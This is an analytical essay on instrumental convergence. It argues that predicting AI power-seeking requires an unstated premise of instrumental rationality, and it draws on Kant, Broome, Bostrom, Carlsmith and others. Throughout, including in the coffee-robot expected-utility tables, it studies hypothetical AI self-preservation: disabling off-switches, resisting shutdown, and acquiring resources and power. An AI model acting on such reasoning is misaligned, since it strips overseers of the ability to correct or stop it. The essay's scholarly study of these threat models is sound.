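# Instrumental rationality as a premise of instrumental convergence arguments

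## How the argument gets from useful goals to pursued goals

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. A final goal, or end, is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal, or means, is something it pursues to help achieve another goal. Researchers who worry about advanced AI use the thesis to predict the behaviour of systems whose final goals nobody knows. If more power makes nearly every end easier to reach, an AI system with nearly any end might compete with people for power.

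Predicting that an agent will seek power because power is useful also requires assuming that the agent reliably takes the means to its ends, a trait that philosophers call instrumental rationality. Early proponents of the instrumental convergence thesis mostly left this assumption unstated, and critics have mostly granted it while disputing other steps of the argument.

### The thesis and its list of goals

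In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He expected such systems to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. His running example was a chess-playing robot. When he presented the paper to AI researchers, in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he predicted that in pursuing its chess goal such a robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

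The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard wording and a list of five goals that later writers have mostly kept:

- Self-preservation. An agent whose end lies in the future can usually do more for it by still being around, even if it places no value on survival as such.
- Goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals. If it loses them, it will stop working for them. Bostrom thinks this goal more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself or change bodies, though he allows exceptions. An agent might rewrite its goals so that others can trust its promises.
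- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning makes for better decisions, but an agent with access to good advice may not find the improvement worth its price.
- Technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning inputs into things the agent values. Here too the agent has to weigh the gain against the cost of developing the technology and learning to use it.
- Resource acquisition. Matter, energy and time serve almost any end. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check, and check again, that it had really made 32, provided that it had nothing better to do with them.

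Bostrom paired the convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent system might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply they would all be easy to build. If it is right, we can't predict what a very intelligent machine would want by assuming it would want what wise people want. The convergence thesis offers another way to predict this, which is to ask what means would serve most of the final goals the machine might have.

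Most AI systems on which anyone could now test the prediction are language models. Developers first train these neural networks to predict human-written text. Further training, called post-training, then turns them into assistants that follow instructions. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries responses or actions, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Developers can then connect the model to tools. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes the resulting "language agents": a user states an objective in ordinary words, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and updates it as feedback comes in.

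None of this training guarantees that a model has ends, or that it reliably pursues any it has. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the example of a text predictor prompted to write an excellent business plan. The system outputs a plan, but it is not planning in the relevant sense, because it does not produce the text to promote any objective of its own.

### What would help and what is worth pursuing

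Bostrom's statement of the convergence thesis contains an inference. He first claims that having certain things would make an agent more likely to reach its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. He then uses the words "implying that" to conclude that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, rejects the inference. Power, technology and resources may well be valuable for a superintelligent agent to have, but it may not be rational for the agent to pursue them, since pursuit takes time and effort, may fail, and displaces other things the agent could be doing. Gallow might do better at many things as a billionaire, but is not at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth is not worth the time it would take to get, even apart from the chance of failure. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is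 to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible might benefit from having better technology, but would only delay the delivery by stopping to develop it.

Some of Gallow's interlocutors reply that a superintelligence could acquire wealth and technology with only minor drawbacks, so the two claims are equivalent in its case. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so calling the drawbacks minor for an unknown agent assumes something about its desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out. This answer seems only partly right. Delay and the risk of failure count against a plan on very many rankings of outcomes, and more capable agents can generally reduce both. Carlsmith points out that hardly anyone sets out to found a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. As power becomes easier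 to get, more agents have reason to take it, though how easy it has to be still depends on what else they want.

Talk of incentives tends to hide the difference. Gallow points out that saying an AI system "will be incentivised" to gain resources can mean either that resources would be valuable to it or that it would be rational for it to go after them. The first reading is weaker and much easier to defend. In his lecture slides, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) moves from incentive to behaviour within a single slide. He writes that a robot with an objective "has an incentive" to disable its own off-switch, and then that a robot uncertain about its objective "won't behave this way". *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why an AI system might treat human override as a cost, is more guarded about its own argument and includes the concession that "direction without magnitude yields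 an incentive, not a prediction".

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides Bostrom's sentence at the same point. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of an agent's final goal being realised, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad's reason for separating the two, which differs a little from Gallow's, is that agents have several goals at once and will not always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Money would serve many of his own goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

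Thorstad adds that an argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim than Goal Pursuit. This claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that agents pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. People who draw a monthly salary, for example, are pursuing money, but not to a dangerous degree.

Even Gallow's stronger claim is about what it would be *rational* for an agent to pursue, whereas Thorstad's Goal Pursuit is about what agents *will* pursue. An agent can have every reason to do something, and no reason not to, and still not do it. Inferring what an agent will do from what it would be rational for it to do therefore requires a premise about the agent.

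### The argument premise by premise

For a single agent and a single means, the argument can run like this:

1. The agent has an end.
2. A certain means would serve that end.
3. The agent believes that the means would serve it.
4. The agent reliably takes the means it believes would serve its ends, so long as nothing it cares about outweighs them.
5. Nothing the agent cares about outweighs this means.
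6. So the agent pursues the means.

Premise 2 is the convergence claim, that the same few means serve a very wide range of ends. If it is true, an observer can identify the means without knowing the end. The objections in Gallow's billionaire case and Thorstad's bank robbery example both concern premise 5, which has to account for the downsides of the means, the agent's other ends, and any better way to achieve the same end.

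In slides for a later lecture, Russell presents his best-known example as a robot's reasoning in three steps: it must fetch the coffee, it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, therefore it must disable its off-switch. Suppose a robot has the end of delivering a cup of coffee, and someone in the corridor may press its off-switch on the way. Disabling the switch would make delivery more likely. Russell's three steps leave out the person, without whom there would be no point in disabling the switch. Suppose also that the robot knows all this and reliably does what it believes will help. It has no aversion to tampering with itself, disabling the switch takes almost no time, and it has no easier way past the person. The robot therefore disables the switch.

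Without premise 4, the robot still has its end, still knows that the switch may stop it from achieving that end, and still has nothing against disabling the switch. But it could set off down the corridor with the switch working, without contradicting any of the remaining premises. People often do something similar. Someone who wants to pass an exam, knows that revising would help and has a free evening may still spend it doing nothing in particular. The remaining premises show that disabling the switch would be sensible for the robot, but not that the robot will do it.

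Having an end may involve some disposition to take the means to it, so one might object that a robot that ignores an obvious means does not really have the end. Bostrom remarks that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, they may need to be functionally integrated with its decision processes, and a robot that never did anything towards getting coffee would hardly count as wanting to deliver some. But this robot goes to the kitchen, works the machine and carries the cup back. It misses only one means, which is not part of the ordinary task. The argument needs a disposition strong enough to extend to off switches, spare computing power and the other things on Bostrom's list, which fetching coffee does not ordinarily involve.

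Premise 4 is a matter of degree, because the conclusion is usually that agents are *likely* to pursue such means. For example, if the robot acts on 95 in 100 of the helpful means it recognises, a prediction that it will disable the switch will probably be right. If it acts on only 20 in 100, the tendency is still worth worrying about, but a prediction that it will disable the switch in a given case will usually be wrong. Longer plans require more reliability at each step. An agent that carries out each step with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, completes a ten-step plan only about 60% of the time.

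Russell's own remedy for the off-switch problem leaves premise 4 unchanged. He proposes making the robot uncertain about its objective and having it learn the objective from human behaviour. A person who reaches for the switch then gives the robot evidence that carrying on would be a mistake, and the 2019 slides include a theorem that the robot has a positive incentive to allow itself to be switched off. This robot may be as good at taking means to its ends as the first one, but its end is different, so different means would serve it.

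It is also hard to tell from a system's behaviour which premise has failed. A robot that leaves its switch alone may not want the coffee much, may not have noticed the switch, may object to tampering, or may fail to take means that it recognises. Carlsmith describes an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, plans strategically to send electricity only to town A. More computing power or more control over the grid would help it do so, but it never considers plans that involve seeking power. Carlsmith accepts that such a system is possible in principle and that training might produce one, but he calls it "a delicate dance", because its planning would have to consistently overlook a fact that the system is in a position to recognise. He also describes a similar system that considers such plans but scores them very low, and he says the line between the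 two is blurry. In the numbered argument, premise 4 fails for the system that never considers the plans, and premise 5 fails for the one that scores them low. The two might behave identically at first, but a system that dislikes seizing control will go on declining to do so as its planning improves, while one that merely overlooks the option may not.

### Who states the premise

Premise 4 is more explicit in some texts than in others. It is hardest to see in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016), a blog post written in some exasperation at people who still rejected the idea. Omohundro writes that if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, "then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". This is advice, and it becomes a prediction only if we assume that a chess robot does what it should. His next remark, that chess robots "should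 be self-protective", could be either advice or a prediction.

Omohundro's longer pieces do contain the premise, as part of how they describe the system. The 2008 talk defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) derives the drives for "a rational system" that maximises expected utility, one that always chooses the option whose outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, have the highest value by its own ranking. If the chess robot maximises expected utility, it will try to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because a future in which it is unplugged contains no chess victories and so ranks very low. For such a system, it follows almost automatically that useful goals will be pursued, because by definition the system takes the option it judges best. Omohundro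 argues separately that AI systems of any design will become rational in this sense. Without that argument, the result covers only systems that already are.

Bostrom includes the premise in what he means by "intelligence", which is something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. So when he writes that intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, he means agents that are good at working out means to ends. This supports premise 3 well, because he argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has. It supports premise 4 less well, because an agent can be skilled at means-ends reasoning without using that skill on every occasion. Bostrom addresses this gap only by writing that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons "and so act" in ways that serve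 its goals.

Elsewhere in the paper he comes close to acknowledging this gap. When discussing orthogonality, he allows in a parenthesis that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain", but he does not return to the point when he discusses convergence. The caveats he attaches to his five goals concern costs, rivals and competing preferences, all of which belong under premise 5. Near the end he considers an agent that recognises the convergent reasons that apply to it, and warns that its behaviour may still be hard to predict because a superintelligence may pursue the instrumental goals in clever ways that no human has thought of. He still takes it to be predictable that the agent would pursue them.

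Carlsmith is much more open about the step. His argument concerns systems that engage in "agentic planning", meaning that they use models of the world to make plans that serve their objectives, and then carry those plans out. Systems need only fit this description closely enough to justify using it to predict their behaviour; they need not maximise expected utility or plan this way in all circumstances. By default, he says, we should expect a system to seek power in a circumstance where it would be planning in pursuit of problematic objectives, gaining power would promote those objectives, and its models put it in a position to recognise this. He writes that he has tried to build "something like the validity of such predictions" into his definitions, and warns that weaker notions of planning may not support them. He lists this part of the argument among his top candidates for places where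 his abstractions might mislead. A reader who accepts the definitions also accepts premise 4, but still has to ask whether any actual system meets them, and showing that a system writes good plans is not enough to establish that it does.

Tarsney states the premise as a condition. He writes that if we can predict that an agent will be minimally instrumentally rational, we can make some non-trivial predictions about its instrumental goals, even if we know nothing about its final goals. In his formal model he assumes something stronger, expected-utility maximisation, which he calls "undeniably a substantive assumption" about what instrumental rationality is. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), an experimental paper, gives a similarly conditional version, in which capability and goal-directedness may make self-preservation and similar goals useful to a system "under some conditions".

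Other writers avoid the question by defining instrumental convergence as only the claim that certain subgoals are useful for a wide range of final goals. Thorstad collects recent formulations of this kind by Adam Bales and colleagues, by Leonard Dung, and by Richard Ngo and Bales. This claim can be true whatever agents are like, but predicting their behavior from it requires premises 3 to 5.

Neither critic challenges premise 4. Gallow grants it in its strongest form by asking what a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires would do if it were ideally rational, and challenges premise 5 instead. Thorstad mentions that many arguments for Goal Pursuit treat AI agents as having goals and optimising for them, and that this "may not be obvious", but then sets the doubt aside and turns to agents with more than one goal.

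## What the instrumental principle requires

Premise 4, that an agent reliably takes the means it believes would serve its ends, resembles a requirement that philosophers have discussed since Kant and now call the instrumental principle. Under this principle, an agent that intends an end and believes that some means is necessary to it must either intend the means or give up the end. The principle is narrower than premise 4 because it covers only means the agent believes are necessary. It is also a standard for judging agents, while premise 4 is a claim about how they behave.

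### The exact requirement

Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* gives an example in which you intend to ride a rollercoaster at a fair and believe that you must stand in line to ride it, but you do not intend to stand in line. We can tell that you are being irrational without knowing whether the ride is worth having or whether you should be at the fair. Kant made the same point with a doctor and a poisoner. If neither intends what he believes necessary to his end, they are irrational in the same way, even though the poisoner's end is murder. A requirement that applies whether or not the end is good suits the convergence argument, which has to cover agents with almost any end, including one whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

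Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, gives a more exact version. Rationality requires an agent to intend a means if, at some moment, the agent intends an end, believes that the end will come about only if the means does, and believes that the means will come about only if it now intends the means. The third condition excludes means that the agent believes will come about anyway. In Broome's example, the Queen intends to catch a plane at ten and believes she will catch it only if she is awake at six. She is getting up at five to feed the corgis anyway, so she can be perfectly rational without intending to be awake at six. Similarly, a coffee robot that is sure nobody will touch its off-switch need not intend anything about the switch.

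The principle also applies only to necessary means. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get him there is not irrational if he doesn't intend to fly, since he may be planning to go by sea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives this example and credits the philosopher Joseph Raz with noticing that, once all the qualifications are in place, opportunities to violate the principle may be very rare.

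### From Kant to Korsgaard

Kant called a requirement a hypothetical imperative if it commands an action only as a means to something the agent wills. For example, "If you intend to go to law school, take the entrance exam" doesn't apply to people who don't intend to go. In the *Groundwork* (1785), he wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, "so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions".

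Willing an end takes more than wanting it. You can coherently want an expensive car for years without intending to do the kind of work that would pay for it. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, likewise denies that we have to take the means to ends we merely desire. So if a language model ranks one outcome above another when a researcher asks, that is not yet evidence enough that it has an end to which the principle applies.

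Kant also called his claim analytic, or true in virtue of its meaning. Taken literally, this would make the principle impossible to violate, since anyone who did not will the means would not really will the end. But Kant thought imperatives are addressed to a will that can disobey them, so a more sensible reading is that rationality *requires* whoever wills the end to will the means. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard made this case in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997). She also pointed out that the requirement should concern the means an agent believes necessary, since neglecting a means one has never heard of is not incoherent.

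On her account, to will an end is to commit yourself to taking the means to it. An agent that fails to take them still had the end, but has broken its own commitment. She also argued that the principle cannot stand alone, because we can be required to take the means to our ends only if some other principle directs us to adopt certain ends. If she is right, a machine with an arbitrary final goal might be under no requirement to pursue it efficiently. This would not undermine the convergence argument, which depends only on the machine actually pursuing its goal efficiently.

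### Taking the means or giving up the end

Philosophers disagree about what the principle requires. On the narrow-scope reading, if you intend an end and believe a means is necessary to it, then rationality requires you to intend that means. On the wide-scope reading, which Broome helped to develop, the requirement covers the whole conditional. Rationality requires that, if you intend the end and hold the belief, you intend the means. You can satisfy this by intending the means, dropping the end, or revising the belief.

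Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow-scope reading, rationality requires him to intend the murder. On the wide-scope reading, it requires him not to hold that ambition and that belief while lacking the intention to kill. He can comply by resigning or by intending the murder, since either would remove the incoherence, even though the murder would be a crime.

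The wide-scope reading does not collapse into the narrow one when we add that the ruler does intend to stay in power. Rippon (2011), in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, shows why with an example about a cat. Necessarily, if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. But even if the cat is on the mat, it doesn't follow that something is *necessarily* on the mat, because the cat could have been elsewhere. Similarly, the ruler could have a different ambition.

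Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, argues for the narrower conclusion in another way. He claims that if we have reason either to take the means or to abandon the end, then we have a reason to do each, though not to do both. Broome replies that you may have excellent reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and could do so by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself, but this gives you no reason to kill yourself. I don't think an observer of machines needs to settle this part of the dispute. Both philosophers accept that an agent can escape the incoherence by abandoning the end, which is enough to weaken a prediction that it will take the means.

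An agent can comply with the instrumental principle by giving up its end as well as by taking the means to it. For example, a robot that finds it can deliver coffee only by knocking someone over might stop trying to deliver it, and this would satisfy the principle. The convergence argument predicts that the agent will take the means, so it also assumes that the agent will keep its end. Whether agents tend to preserve their goals is a separate question.

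### Three standards of rising strength

An agent that satisfies the instrumental principle may still be very bad at getting what it wants, because in an uncertain world few means are strictly necessary and most only improve the odds. Rippon calls his version of the principle "weak but plausible" and expects a complete account of instrumental rationality to include further principles. Broome mentions one, that a rational agent intends the means it thinks *best* for its end.

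A somewhat stronger standard than the instrumental principle covers facilitative means, which make an end easier or more likely to be reached but are not necessary for it. Raz uses "facilitating" more broadly, for any step that helps, such as filling the car with petrol or buying a train ticket when you have reason to be in Oxford. He holds that an undefeated reason to do something gives us reason to follow any one, but only one, of the plans that would facilitate it. The strength of that reason varies with each plan's advantages and drawbacks.

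Raz writes about what people have reason to do, whatever their ends. A mother who cares only about her career still has reason to buy food for her child. To apply the idea to machines with arbitrary goals, we have to replace those reasons with the agent's own ends. The facilitative standard then keeps the instrumental principle and adds that an agent must not settle on a plan if the agent judges that a further available step would improve its chances enough to outweigh the step's disadvantages. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that an agent reliably meets this standard.

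Whether a step is worth taking depends partly on what the agent will do afterwards. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe a Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission. If he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review, so accepting does little to get the book reviewed. An AI agent that tends to abandon long plans would similarly gain less from their early steps.

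Expected-utility maximisation is stronger again. It requires an agent to compare all its options and choose one with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *a* is an option and the sum runs over every possible outcome *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to *o* if it takes *a*, and U(*o*) is the value it places on *o*. A maximiser meets the facilitative standard because a plan that omits a worthwhile step has lower expected utility than the same plan with it. The formula is about options rather than intentions, but if we treat the chosen plan as what the agent intends, a maximiser will not plan for an end while leaving out something it believes the end requires.

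Suppose the coffee robot from the numbered argument can now avoid the person by using a back corridor, and disabling its switch takes long enough for the coffee to cool. The robot assigns a value of 100 to a delivered cup and 0 to an undelivered one, and subtracts from that value for any delay.

| Option | Chance of delivery | Cost of delay | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk past the person with the switch working | 80% | 0 | 80 |
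| Disable the switch, then walk past | 99% | 10 | 89 |
| Take the back corridor with the switch working | 95% | 2 | 93 |

A robot that walks straight past the person satisfies the instrumental principle. It intends to make the coffee and carry it down the corridor, and it does not believe it has to do anything about the switch, since it will probably get through anyway. But it falls short of the facilitative standard, because disabling the switch would gain 19 points of expected value and lose 10. Its expected utility is also 13 points below the maximum.

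A robot that disables the switch meets the facilitative standard, since no further step would be worth taking. But it is not maximising, because taking the back corridor scores four points higher. In this case, the strictest standard favours leaving the switch alone. If the penalty for disabling the switch were only 2 points, disabling it would have an expected utility of 97, and a maximiser would do it. Greater rationality moves the robot towards the option with the highest expected utility, which need not be the one that worries us.

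### Requirements and predictions

None of these standards describes what agents do. In *Is rationality normative?*, Broome (2007) compares rationality with Catholicism, which requires people not to eat meat on Fridays. Eating meat on a Friday is incorrect by that rule, but Broome points out that this doesn't settle whether anyone has a reason to follow it. It also doesn't settle whether anyone does. To predict whether someone will eat meat on a Friday, we would need to know whether she is an observant Catholic.

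People do break the instrumental principle. In another of Broome's examples, a man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs about his situation. In real life, rage, depression, distraction and grief can cause similar failures.

Some philosophers doubt that failure of this kind is possible. *Against All Reason?* sets two tests for any version of the norm: it must be reasonable to expect agents to comply, and possible for them not to. It concludes that some versions pass one test and some the other, but none passes both. If violation were impossible, we could safely predict an agent's behaviour from its ends, but it would be harder to find out what those ends are. If a robot ignored a means it believed necessary for delivering coffee,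 that would show it did not intend to deliver any, no matter what else it did towards delivering it. If violation is possible, we can use other evidence to attribute the end to the robot, but then we need separate evidence that it reliably takes the means it believes necessary.

Way considers a position between these two, on which having an intention involves only a *disposition* to take the means. Korsgaard argues for something similar when she writes that if she always let timidity, idleness or depression derail her, she would never really will an end. This view supports the convergence argument a little, since anything that has ends must sometimes take the means to them. But it doesn't specify how often, and, as the earlier coffee robot example showed, the disposition need not extend to disabling an off-switch.

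### What counts as a violation

Because the principle applies to a combination of attitudes, showing that an agent has violated it takes more than showing that it failed to do something useful. Four things have to be true at the same time:

- The agent holds the end. It has to intend the outcome, and wanting it or rating it highly is not enough. Instructions are evidence about a language model's ends, but the model may not have adopted the goal they assign.
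- It believes that the means is necessary. A driver who wrongly believes that a certain road leads to Memphis, and takes it for that reason, is coherent but lost. An agent that never connects the means with its end, or thinks another route would work, may be ignorant without being incoherent.
- It believes that the means is available and depends on its intending it now. A new doctoral student who has not yet formed an intention to submit her final paperwork can trust herself to do so when the time comes.
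- It neither intends the means nor gives up the end. A system that stops work and reports that it will not finish the task may have given up the end, in which case it has not violated the principle.

Because these conditions must hold at the same time, violations are hard to identify in language models. A researcher might establish in one conversation that a model believes a means is necessary, then see it neglect that means in another. The model may have violated the principle, or it may not have had the belief in the second conversation.

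Showing that an agent has failed to maximise expected utility requires even more information, because the observer also needs to know the agent's probabilities and values. Suppose the robot that walked straight past the person dislikes tampering with itself and taking detours by 15 points each. Disabling the switch is then worth 74 and taking the back corridor 78, so walking past is the best option at 80. An observer who can freely add likes and dislikes can make almost any choice fit expected utility maximisation. Experiments that test whether models act on their preferences therefore have to measure those preferences separately from the behaviour the preferences are meant to predict.

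### A formal test of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to identify a system's intentions without relying on what it says about them. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would not have started the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if something else were certain to destroy the car.

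The formal version compares the policy that the agent follows, π, with an alternative that it could have followed, π′. It asks whether

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with certain outcomes fixed as they would be under π).

If this holds, those outcomes are enough to explain why the agent chose π over π′. The definition also requires that no smaller set of fixed outcomes be enough, to exclude side effects like the ruined car.

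The coffee robot, for example, has an expected utility of 89 if it disables the switch and then walks past the person, compared with 80 if it simply walks past. If the switch were already disabled, simply walking past would give a 99% chance of delivery with no delay, for an expected utility of 99. Since 99 is more than 89, the robot's reason for choosing the longer plan over simply walking past was to disable the switch, so it disabled the switch intentionally.

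Ward and colleagues use a similar robot to show that their definition satisfies means-end consistency, a condition they take from earlier work by Hal Ashton. The condition requires that an agent that intends a final result also intends any intermediate results necessary to it. Their robot fetches coffee by acquiring beans, operating an espresso machine and resisting its own shutdown, and it intends all three.

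Ashton's condition resembles the instrumental principle, but it tests definitions of intention, whereas the instrumental principle tests agents. A definition fails Ashton's condition if it counts the coffee as intended but not the beans that the robot had to get first. Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, which concerns its reasons for what it actually did. If a robot sets off for the coffee and ignores a step that it believes necessary, then under their definition it does not intend that step, and the definition includes no standard for whether it should have. The definition can therefore help to establish what an agent was trying to do, but not whether it broke the instrumental principle.

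Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, for cases where nobody can inspect the agent's beliefs or values. An observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. They tried this on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

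In another demonstration, GPT-4 was given the goal of making the user say "banana" and told that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it first needed to get the user to say "monkey", steered the conversation until the user said it, and then moved on to "banana". The model took a means that its instructions had described as necessary, but the case was easy, and the instructions also told it to reason logically towards the goal.

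In a third case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence may have changed the model's beliefs or goals as well as guaranteeing an outcome, and an observer can tell what the model intended only if its beliefs and goals stay the same.

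The behavioural test also rests on a strong assumption about rationality. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their original definition if the agent maximises expected utility under every intervention and changes its policy only when doing so strictly increases its expected utility. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough for the test to be useful, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet the assumption. A researcher who used the test to show that a model is instrumentally rational would therefore be assuming much of the conclusion.

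## Which convergent goals follow from which requirement

An agent can satisfy the instrumental principle without pursuing most of the goals on Bostrom's list, because extra resources, sharper thinking and power over other people are rarely necessary for its ends. They usually only make success more likely or easier. The case for these goals therefore has to rest on the facilitative standard or on expected-utility maximisation, and under either, it depends on what the agent would have to give up to pursue them.

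### Survival, resources and power

Survival is the convergent goal that is most plausibly a necessary means. Suppose the coffee robot believes that someone in the corridor will certainly switch it off unless it disables the switch, that nobody will turn it back on, and that there is no other route. The instrumental principle then requires it either to intend to disable the switch or to give up on delivering the coffee. But once the coffee is delivered, that end no longer requires the robot to survive. Nor does the robot need to survive if another machine would finish the job. Some ends even count against survival. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to kill itself.

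A finite task gives an agent a reason to keep running after finishing it only under the strictest standard of rationality, which requires the agent to maximise. A maximiser that has delivered the coffee might stay switched on to check that the cup arrived, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips. Each further check achieves almost nothing, so even a slight dislike of wasting electricity would make switching off the better option. But an agent with an open-ended goal, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, loses something whenever it stops.

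Resources can be necessary too, up to the amount the task requires. A robot with a flat battery, for example, has to charge it before going anywhere. Gathering more than the task requires can be irrational, as in Gallow's errand to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible. Suppose a robot already has the money for the milk and a 98% chance of bringing it home, and that spending an hour collecting more cash would raise the chance to 99%. If success is worth 100 points and each minute of delay subtracts a tenth of a point, collecting the cash adds 1 expected point and subtracts 6. The instrumental principle does not require the robot to collect the extra cash, and the other two standards rule it out.

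Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition concerns agents that can expand using very few resources. He argues that once an agent can build self-copying space probes, a single launch could secure much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the extra matter and energy to plan better for that planet and defend it better. He adds that agents without such technology may often find that expansion is not worth the resources it takes. His prediction is therefore best supported for agents that are already very powerful. It also holds only if they are close to maximisers, because some of the gains he describes are very small.

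Better thinking is usually helpful but not essential. In standard models of decision-making, the value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do with it than without it. Bostrom notes that this value is never negative in these models, but it is zero if the information would not change any decision, and real agents also have to use resources to learn. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. An agent with inconsistent probabilities could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but it has little reason to correct them if it never bets. Bostrom does expect an agent to have a very strong reason for cognitive enhancement in one special case, when it has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence.

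A robot that makes coffee would benefit from a faster coffee machine but can manage with the old one. Whether a technology is an improvement at all depends on the agent's goals. Mechanised looms made cloth more efficiently, but Bostrom points out that handloom weavers may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them.

Power over other people is necessary for a few ends, such as governing a country. The coffee robot would be safer with authority over everyone in the corridor, but it can deliver coffee without it. Gallow shows that claims about power also depend heavily on how power is defined. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then more of it is always worth having, but only in the sense that free birthday candles are worth having. On this definition, what counts as power depends on an agent's ends, and an agent can gain power without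 humanity losing any. If power means having more options, it can have drawbacks, since more options take longer to choose between and may cause resentment.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational to neglect a means that is helpful but not necessary. Sergio Tenenbaum holds that an agent is irrational if it knowingly fails to pursue at least one sufficient means to an end it is pursuing, and John Brunero argues against this. Even Tenenbaum's requirement would do little to support the convergence argument, because a robot that is already carrying out an adequate plan is pursuing a sufficient means and does not have to gather resources as well.

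### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not support another goal on Bostrom's list, the preservation of final goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends on the basis of reasons. The convergence thesis is supposed to hold for agents with almost any ends, so its defenders can appeal only to means-rationality. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

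1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the required means to the goals it has.
2. Until an agent abandons a goal, it can take all the means that the goal requires of it.
3. Once it has abandoned the goal, means-rationality no longer requires it to take means to that goal.
4. So there is no time at which abandoning the goal makes it fail to take a required means to a goal it has.
5. So means-rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

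Southan defended *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* in a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In one example from that discussion, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. She no longer has the goal by then, so turning down the cake is not a failure to pursue it.

One reader replied with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue. She knows she will lose this goal, and never finish, unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day and does not press it. According to the reader, she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal and is choosing something she knows will defeat it. Southan and his co-authors call this the delay objection. They answer that means-rationality does not forbid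 setting yourself up to fail at a goal you will no longer have when the failure comes. The reader responded that an agent is irrational if it neglects a necessary means, whether or not it ever fails at a goal it still has.

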